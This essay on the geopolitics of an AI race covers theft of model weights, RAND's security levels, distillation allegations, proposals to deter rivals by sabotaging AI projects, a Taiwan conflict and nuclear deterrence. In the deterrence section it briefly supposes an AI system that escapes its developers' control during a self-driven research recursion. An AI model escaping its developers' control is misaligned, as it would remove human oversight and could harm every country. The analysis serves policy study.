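| Route | What it can yield | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a network | The full model, if the intruder copies the weights | Chips to run it |
| Recruiting or planting an insider | The full model, if the insider can reach the weights; otherwise methods, code or designs | Chips, and for methods also data and engineers |
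| Distillation | Part of the model's abilities | The original weights and methods |
| Smuggling or renting chips | Computing power | A model to run or train |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can do it as an ordinary customer, by sending a model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Its model learns to answer similarly, but only on the kinds of task it has seen. A developer can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it for internal use, but that would not stop an intruder from stealing the weights.

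### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. They range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to picking up the faint signals that computers give off. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

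| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations, of which a top state can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | 8 |

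At Level 5, a developer would keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies it needs to serve customers. Nobody could work near the weights unsupervised. The developer would have to make its own software and hardware or get them from an extremely reliable source. It would also have to provide personal security for its executives and look for unknown flaws in its own systems. RAND wrote in 2024 that Level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

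One measure, which RAND introduces at Level 4, is to limit how fast data can leave the hardware that holds the weights. The weights are so large that a low limit would make copying them very slow. If they fill two terabytes, a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, copying them would take about six months, even for a thief who had got past every other defence. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

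The experts disagreed even more about the top levels in general. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's most important operations. The levels therefore summarize divided opinion, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they describe.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn Level 5 into specific requirements. The draft assumes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It requires each store of weights to stay in a single building and staff to carry large transfers between buildings on encrypted disks or similar devices. These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough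 without government help.

### How secure are the laboratories?

A speaker in the presentation *Security* points out that no company publishes its level, so the ratings are outsiders' estimates. An undated forum summary, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at Level 2 or 3 and said that Level 5 could take five years of research. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the leading companies at roughly Level 3. If that is right, they can probably keep out criminals but not the intelligence services of China or any other leading cyber power.

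According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic was once the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states, while Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than Level 4. In the article's assessment, none of the companies was on track to have protection against states by the time they expected AI to speed up AI research dramatically. A theft would do the most damage at that time, because the thief could use the stolen model to start its own intelligence explosion.

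Known lapses are a better guide to how secure the companies are than their published safety frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. Such access lets people query a model and perhaps distil it, but does not necessarily give them its weights.

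A company can also become less secure without changing anything, because attackers can improve. RAND's security levels depend on what attackers can do, and its experts based their judgments on attackers' abilities in 2024. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. A criminal group with a model like GPT-6 Astra might soon be able to do what only a state could do when RAND drew up its list.

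Nevo, who led RAND's work, proposes a national programme to reach Level 5. The case for public money is that a company pays the whole cost of better security, while much of the benefit goes to its country. A company that spent heavily on security could also fall behind a competitor that spent less.

### What is proved and what is alleged

The best-proven case of theft involves an insider. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them while secretly dealing with two Chinese technology companies. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it, so the verdict does not show that Beijing was behind the theft. The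 files described how to build and run the machines used to train AI, and did not include a model's weights.

The evidence on distillation is harder to check. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House accused mainly Chinese groups of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", and China rejected the charge. Outsiders cannot examine Anthropic's records of which accounts sent the questions, and those records do not show how much the answers improved the Chinese models. A limit on the number of questions from each user, one of RAND's defences, might achieve little against a company using many accounts.

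Good results from a Chinese company don't prove that it copied. DeepSeek's models came close to leading American ones with about a tenth of the computing power, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute partly to DeepSeek's own better methods. They also note that its reported training cost of $5.6 million excluded earlier research, and that analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million.

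The most prominent case of 2026 involved the chipmaker Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November, after reports that he had had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a Chinese businesswoman. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that is a large Nvidia customer. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after affair with alleged Chinese spy* (Myers and Moran, 2026), she was allegedly tasked with gathering information about Huang and American AI chips, and with encouraging Nvidia to make its most advanced chips available to China.

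None of this has been proved in public. Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife but did not say with whom. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, and China called the spying claims "groundless" and "a smear", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The board said this on the day it announced its inquiry, before the inquiry had any findings. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* notes that there is no public evidence that Huang knowingly took part in an intelligence operation. Nvidia did not say why he left, and his departure also followed a report of a relationship with a subordinate.

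Separately, the Commerce Department has investigated whether Megaspeed helped send restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking American export rules, according to Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls*. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed's business. Outlook India reports that Singapore never investigated Alice Huang over intelligence links, but Review Nepal reports that it did and found too little evidence to prosecute.

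If the allegations are true, influence may have mattered more to China than secrets. Huang had helped persuade the Trump administration to let Nvidia sell chips to China again. But his lobbying is poor evidence that anyone manipulated him, because Nvidia had an obvious reason to want those sales. Customers based in China accounted for $7.9 billion of its revenue in the three months to July 2026, about 8 per cent of the total.

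No one showed in any of these cases that a state had copied the weights of a leading American model. In 2024, RAND knew of one leak of a leading model's weights, or arguably two, but did not attribute either to a state. This is only slightly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

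### Does theft defeat the purpose of racing?

A state racing to superintelligence needs a lead over its rival, but theft can erase that lead however fast the state moves. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen model weights could wipe out years of advantage and intensify the race.

Suppose, for example, that AI progress comes in equal levels and that two states start together. The leader gains one level every six months, and its rival gains one a year by its own efforts. The leader then sprints and doubles its pace. The table shows each state's level after two years if the rival steals nothing, and if it can copy whatever the leader had six months earlier.

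| Leader's pace | Leader | Rival without theft | Rival with theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Doubled | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Without theft, the sprint widens the gap from two levels to six. With theft, it widens the gap only from one level to two, and the rival ends up at level 6 instead of level 3. The sprint gives the leader a slightly larger lead, but it also makes the rival much stronger and leaves both states with systems that are harder to control.

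Theft would also spoil Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and use part of it for safety work. If the leader paused for six months in this example, its rival would catch up. A leader that did not know about the theft might pause at the wrong time because it thought it was safely ahead. The thief might also understand the stolen system less well than the people who built it.

Defenders of racing can reply that the leader might still be far ahead after its weights are stolen, because it would keep its chips. If those chips could run the equivalent of Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers, a rival with the same model but a tenth of the computing power could run only 10 million. The rival would also lack the engineers to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue similarly that stolen methods are valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and talent to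 use them.

Having more chips would help preserve the leader's advantage after a theft if that advantage comes from running many copies of a model, as it would in a long weapons research programme or a rapid industrial expansion. It would help less against cyberattacks, which need so little computing power that a state with few chips could attack many targets with a stolen model. A rival can also get more chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Chip restrictions and protection of the model weights therefore depend on each other, because a rival that gets either a comparable model or more chips gains less if it lacks the other.

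### The price of secrecy

Tight security slows research. Ideas about AI often come from combining work in different areas, but at the highest security level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret areas. Staff could not work on the protected methods from home, their employer would restrict their travel, and they might have to live on site. Some of RAND's experts also wanted to cut the number of people with access to a model's weights to a few dozen at most, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

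A laboratory that waits too long may be unable to tighten its security in time. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to switch to Level 5 within six months of deciding to, if they have already spent years on buildings and hardware. But the leader could be only six months ahead. Switching early would slow a laboratory's research before it was sure the switch was needed, but if it delayed, it might have its model stolen during the switch.

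Government-style vetting would probably also exclude many foreign researchers. In June, the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 briefly barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models. Some excluded researchers could take their skills to a rival country, so a measure against theft could give away some of the knowledge it was meant to protect. Keeping them is also risky, because a foreign government may be able to threaten their relatives. Ding's conviction shows that the danger from insiders is real, but a rule based on nationality would punish many loyal foreigners and miss any disloyal citizen.

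Outsiders would find it harder to check whether the systems were safe. At the second-highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reviews of what staff publish and say on social media. These reviews could protect a training method, but a company could also use them to hide an accident. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, which would give more people access to secrets. A laboratory could vet the evaluators like its own staff and let them test a model without being able to copy it. That would preserve some scrutiny, though fewer people could challenge the evaluators' findings.

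Tighter security would also leave rival governments knowing less about the leading state's progress. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this can make a race safer, but a government that knows less may also assume the worst. If American companies moved their research into guarded buildings with government-vetted staff, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a secret programme to build superintelligence, even if the only aim was to prevent theft. The companies could reduce this fear by guarding the weights while still publishing tests of their models' capabilities, though China might doubt results it could not check. If China could no longer copy the leading models or judge how far ahead they were, it would have more reason to consider sabotaging them.

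## Would a state sabotage or attack a rival's AI project?

A state that can neither copy nor match its rival's best AI system might try to stop the rival from finishing it. It could corrupt the model's training data, cut off the data centre's power or bomb the building. Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could discourage the superpowers from racing to superintelligence. Others think the threat would make war between them more likely.

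### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put it forward in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. That September, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument and replied to its critics.

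The argument starts from the premise that if only one state had superintelligence, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, even over nuclear powers. Other states could not rely on its promises. For example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure Russia.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. This would also threaten other states if it went wrong, because a system that escaped its developers' control could harm every country, including the developers' allies.

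Rivals would therefore have a strong motive for sabotage, and they seem to have the means. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains. A government that knows this should expect its rivals to wreck any attempt to get far ahead of them, and so should not try.

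The sabotage could begin with mild steps and become more severe if the rival carried on.

| Step | Example | Main risk for the state that takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Recruiting a laboratory's staff | The rival may think it is stealing the technology |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly corrupting a training run | The rival may repair the damage and carry on |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's power or cooling | The damage may spread to hospitals and homes |
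| Physical strike | Firing missiles at a data centre | War |

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* extends the list to killing leading AI researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States, where its electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continent.

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead act before its rival had finished building superintelligence.

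Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so they propose ways to make the threats less likely to start a war. Governments would discuss in advance what would provoke them, and would try the mildest steps first. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that made them seem to be preparing to race ahead. They would also let each other check what the data centres were doing, so that no state attacked one that was only running a chatbot. Hendrycks and Khoja hope these measures would hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

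### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that MAIM combines two claims. One is a forecast that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop any state from developing superintelligence alone. The other is that this would be good.

For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, though he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. He breaks the forecast into three premises and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true:

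- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three estimates gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM works as forecast. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China causes a six-month delay, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so but the United States refuses to back down. Sabotage would then have started a confrontation without settling it. The estimates are one researcher's judgement. Lowering each by ten percentage points would cut the chance of success to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39 per cent.

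Critics have attacked the first premise in particular. In April 2025 Delaney and Peter Wildeford argued that the two countries were probably only months apart in AI, which made a decisive advantage doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that an intelligence recursion could quickly turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also doubted that governments would see the danger in time. The reply to this objection is stronger, because intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. An agency could therefore have sabotage tools ready long before its government had thought much about superintelligence.

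Someone could accept the forecast and still dislike the result. Delaney thinks that judgment depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much slowing down would help researchers learn to control AI, and whether a future shared with China would be much worse than one America dominated. Someone who thinks control is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of missile strikes to get one, while someone who thinks the strikes would probably lead to nuclear war would not.

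The two views lead to opposite policies on security. Supporters of MAIM have a reason to oppose Level 5, the highest of RAND's security levels, because it would stop rivals from spying on a laboratory or sabotaging it through cyberattacks. Supporters of an American lead would want Level 5 and underground data centres. The United States therefore cannot fully protect its models from theft and also leave its projects exposed enough to spying and sabotage for MAIM to work.

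### Could a state tell when to act?

MAIM requires each state to know roughly how close its rival is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either state could know this. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm that leaves no such trace. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed far less hardware than its American competitors, surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

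Progress may also come too fast for spies to report, and from many laboratories at once. Arnold thinks the United States would have the harder task, because Chinese laboratories are probably more difficult to infiltrate than Western ones. Spying could itself cause a crisis, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its work.

A government could misjudge a rival's AI project in two ways. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China was rushing to build superintelligence. Or it might not notice a new kind of model until too late. A government that thinks the second mistake would be fatal will prefer attacking too early to attacking too late. Its rival can work this out and may decide to attack even earlier.

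Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They say any state that feared a rival's superintelligence would have to guess how close the rival was to building it, and inspections would improve that guess. This is a fair reply about the information, but a government's plans determine how it acts on a bad guess. Officials with no plan for sabotage might respond to a false alarm by spending more on their own AI, while officials who have prepared attacks and publicly promised to use them may feel obliged to go ahead.

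### Where would the red line be?

Several critics object that MAIM has no clear red line at which a state would attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named one, the intelligence recursion. Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave a rival no time to respond once it began. Delaney writes that a state could instead add computing power and automation a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

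Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Abecassis that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that states could agree on an earlier line if it proved faster. They also argue that the line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. If all else failed, a state could use a first act of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

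The comparison with infrastructure has a weakness, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but AI research happens inside companies. The change from today's coding agents to full automation may happen gradually, as people check a little less of the work each month, so even the company might not be able to say exactly when it happened.

Sabotage is also a poor way to send a message. If a state corrupts an American training run, the United States is warned only if the developers realise it was sabotage and know who did it and why. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a state whoever carries it out. That may be true of the general risk, but a state that uses a small attack to show what it will not tolerate needs the victim to know who was responsible, and it then loses the protection of secrecy.

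### How much would sabotage achieve?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that a believable threat of sabotage might still fail to deter a state from pursuing its AI project. The state would lose the project if it gave in, and would lose much the same if it ignored the threat and was sabotaged, so it would have little reason not to try.

Suppose a state values having superintelligence at 100 points and not having it at 0, and its rival's sabotage would succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the state holds back, it gets 0. If it races, it has a one in five chance of getting 100, worth 20 on average, so it races. The threat of sabotage would deter it if failing left it more than 25 points worse off than holding back, for example because it had wasted a fortune on data centres. The threat would also work if the rival offered to hold back too, and the state valued that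 outcome at more than 20.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research even if nobody attacked. If it pressed on anyway, it would also reveal that it was hostile, and others could then justify stronger action. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because it may push a state towards less dangerous ways of building it. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also agree to limit its own. The threat of sabotage therefore looks most useful as part of a bargain.

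In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. The raid gives some idea of what sabotage can do to a single site. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. Instead it began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium at other sites, and international inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one.

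Most experts attribute Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, to the United States and Israel. It got into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz even though the control systems had no direct internet connection. It made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued to add to its stock of enriched uranium, but did not go to war over the attack.

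Similar sabotage might work well against AI for a time. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so developers could spend weeks looking for an innocent fault. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) attributes the risk of sabotage partly to American data centres' dependence on Chinese-made components, many of which China could tamper with. Delaney suggests that China might only need to claim that it had hidden something harmful in an American model, because the armed forces might then be afraid to use it.

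Lasting damage would be harder to do. Iraq had one reactor at Osirak, whereas the leading AI companies have many data centres and can keep copies of a model's weights in several of them. An attacker could destroy one data centre and its expensive chips, but the weights and the researchers' knowledge would survive elsewhere, so the most likely result is a delay. Even a six-month delay could let a follower draw level, because the UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of about that length on cyber tasks.

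### Would a nuclear power believe the threat?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think the threat is not credible, as he explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. An attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets in a superpower's homeland to stop its AI programme by force, and neither the United States nor China can do that without nuclear weapons. Each would also watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which would make misunderstandings more likely.

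Using long-range missiles against American data centres would pose a further problem for China, according to Delaney, because the United States could not be sure that they carried ordinary explosives. American officials might think a nuclear attack was under way and respond accordingly. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might assume that a new one was a bluff.

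The RAND researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the danger. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became normal. A state could also show it was serious by escalating gradually from mild attacks to stronger ones.

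This reply works better for cyberattacks than for missiles. States already break into each other's networks without going to war, so such a threat is easy to believe. But if the victim repairs the damage and carries on, the attacker must either give up or do something much more dangerous. Milder attacks put pressure on a determined rival mainly because the rival fears what might follow.

Some of the RAND researchers would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Mueller's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups. A state can protect its data centres so that an attack seems likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the potential attacker a better alternative, such as shared technology. Retaliation is the least useful of the three against covert sabotage, because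 the victim may not know whom to punish.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and spread out and protect its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the AI industry more resilient. These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only if each side's projects remain easy to damage.

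The disagreement is about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps over a long period, becoming superhuman in some fields years before others, so that no single moment would give a state control over its rivals. If he is right, a well-protected data centre poses little threat to other states. But if a rapid intelligence explosion is possible, the same data centre could allow a state to leap ahead, and its rivals would be unable to stop it.

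### When would a government decide to attack?

A government considering a preventive attack has to weigh how much power it expects to lose by waiting, how likely the attack is to succeed and how the victim would respond. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms, and think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

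An American decision of this kind is no longer unthinkable in Washington. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended a practice exercise on preventing a Chinese AGI, which would examine when and how the United States might step in. Its author, Jacob Stokes, said at a launch event that government agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on data centres, according to a South China Morning Post account quoted in ludditus's *Quick Luddite Notes*. The recommendation was to study an attack, but the headline of OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) makes it sound like a call for one. Chinese officials who saw the headline may not have made that distinction.

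For now, the United States has little to gain from attacking. Its officials think it is ahead, and CNAS concludes that AGI would not automatically bring either country geopolitical dominance. American bombers and missiles could reach many Chinese data centres, but Chinese companies also rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia, which the United States is very unlikely to bomb. Washington can tighten export controls on those data centres instead. Above all, China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, or by sabotaging American power and water systems to which groups such as Volt Typhoon have gained access.

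The United States might have more reason to attack if it built AGI first. It would then have a monopoly to protect, and new AI tools might make an attack more likely to succeed and help weaken the retaliation. This may be why an attack to preserve a monopoly is the more likely kind. These changes would also give China reason to fear an American victory in the race, even if the United States had shown no wish to attack before.

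China is behind the United States, so it has more to fear from waiting. But its government plans to use AI for gradual economic growth, and Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials do not see a strategic defeat approaching. Chinese leaders may also expect to catch up by copying American models. If they did decide to act against an American project, covert sabotage would be far more attractive than missiles, because American laboratories have weak security and a missile strike on American soil would almost certainly bring a military response.

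American efforts to prevent theft could make sabotage more attractive to China, but would also make cyber sabotage harder. China might then have to choose between accepting American superiority and doing something much riskier.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, in response to an American military operation. The attack shows that drones can damage expensive data centres. It is weak evidence that a state would start a war to prevent an AI breakthrough, because Iran had a different aim and was retaliating in a conflict that had already begun.

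Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the technology in all these cases. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND research that experts who persuade policymakers that AI will transform the balance of power may also persuade them to consider an attack. If the experts are right, keeping quiet would be no safer, because governments would discover the danger late and have to decide in a hurry.

### Taiwan

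The AI race could also lead to a war over Taiwan, even if no state attacks a data centre. Taiwan has the world's most advanced chip factories, and American AI companies depend on them. China's claim to the island is much older than the AI race, but the race could affect whether and when China acts on it.

If Washington stops China from buying the best chips, China has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories in Taiwan that make them. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played governments and companies. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator's judgement is not evidence of what Beijing would do, though the reasoning is plausible.

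China would probably gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip factories, because they need foreign machines, materials and engineers that would stop arriving in a war. China could gain more by denying the chips to the United States, and a naval blockade might be enough to do this. But a blockade would take effect slowly because the chips already in American data centres would keep running, so it could do little to stop a project that was only months from superintelligence. It could also interrupt China's own large purchases of less advanced Taiwanese chips, and China would risk a war with the United States for an uncertain gain.

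The race could also make the United States more willing to fight. A president who believed that Taiwanese chips would decide who got superintelligence first would find it harder to accept a blockade of Taiwan. Washington might see the blockade as a bid to win the AI race, even if Beijing saw it as the last stage of the Chinese civil war. Delaney notes that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, an attack on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem much less outlandish. Sabotage that both had avoided in peacetime could then become an ordinary part of the war.

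### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues for faster AI progress, even though most of these dangers look like reasons to slow down. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she says she thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and more visible progress, she argues, would end this period sooner.

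Kreps also expects AGI to help governments avoid war. Before imposing a blockade, for instance, leaders could use it to estimate the economic damage and how the other side might interpret the move. If rival governments' systems produced similar forecasts, the governments would be less likely to surprise each other. She considers a single system under the United Nations unrealistic. Governments and companies would instead build their own and agree on common ways to test them. She concedes that the systems could make errors, and that leaders who trusted them too much could accidentally cause the crisis they wanted to avoid.

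Her argument depends on speed, but it also assumes that governments can see how well their rivals' systems perform and how much computing power they use. She admits that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage. States in a fast race would have more reason to hide, to prevent theft and sabotage. If they hid their progress, speed would make matters worse, because a government that received an alarming report would have less time to find out whether it was true.

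Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against speed in the same collection. He says that competition leads developers to neglect safety, and that rapid and complicated change makes international crises likely. He and Kreps also disagree about how much time is left. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, and on her timeline faster development could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, faster development would shorten the wait only slightly and take away time that governments need to prepare.

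Kreps's own historical example also supports openness more than speed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and both superpowers had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s, but each was still uncertain about how the other would use its nuclear weapons during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

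## Could the race weaken nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle for any country that hopes to turn a lead in AI into dominance. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so neither can safely invade or disarm the other. Better AI would change that only if it let one of them attack without suffering nuclear retaliation.

### What deterrence depends on

A state deters a nuclear attack if it can strike back after suffering one, which strategists call a secure second strike. Enough of its weapons have to survive, so nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and move them around on trucks. Someone with the authority to order a launch also has to survive and be able to reach the crews. Britain's prime minister writes letters by hand telling the commanders of its missile submarines what to do if the government is destroyed, and the letters are kept in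 safes on board.

A state with such forces doesn't have to match its enemy's strength. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today even the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about what is at stake can outbid a stronger one.

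Fearon thinks AI could end this situation only by making possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a near-perfect defence against the enemy's retaliation.

### Finding every launcher

To disarm a nuclear power by force, an attacker has to locate all its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time and destroy them before they can fire. AI might help by combining data from thousands of sensors and finding patterns that human analysts miss. But the sensors have to cover enough of the ocean and land, and the attacker also needs enough fast, accurate weapons within range.

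Even very high reliability might not be enough. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. At 99.9 per cent for each launcher, the chance of complete success would rise to 90 per cent, but the attacker could not test the whole plan to find out which figure was right. Fearon contrasts such an attack with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but runs every day, so its operators can learn from its faults.

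The defender can also make the search harder. Fearon draws on work by Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that decoys and other deception could make it too hard for any computer. No AI system can predict a route that a commander chooses by tossing a coin in private. If the oceans became transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and China could put them in Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

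### Shooting down the reply

A missile defence has to detect each missile, tell real warheads from decoys and hit the warheads within minutes. AI could improve the tracking and sorting, but the defender would still need enough interceptors in the right places. Attackers can overwhelm the defences with cheap decoys, or use hypersonic and orbital weapons that change course unpredictably. They can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a state might smuggle in small nuclear bombs the same way. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently partly because it worried about American missile defences.

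An attacker could combine an imperfect first strike with an imperfect defence, whereas Fearon treats a disarming strike and a perfect defence as alternatives. A defence that faced 100 missiles would have to stop 99 to let only one through. If a first strike had already destroyed 95, the defence would have to stop only four of the remaining five. The attacker would still have to accept losing a city to the missile that got through.

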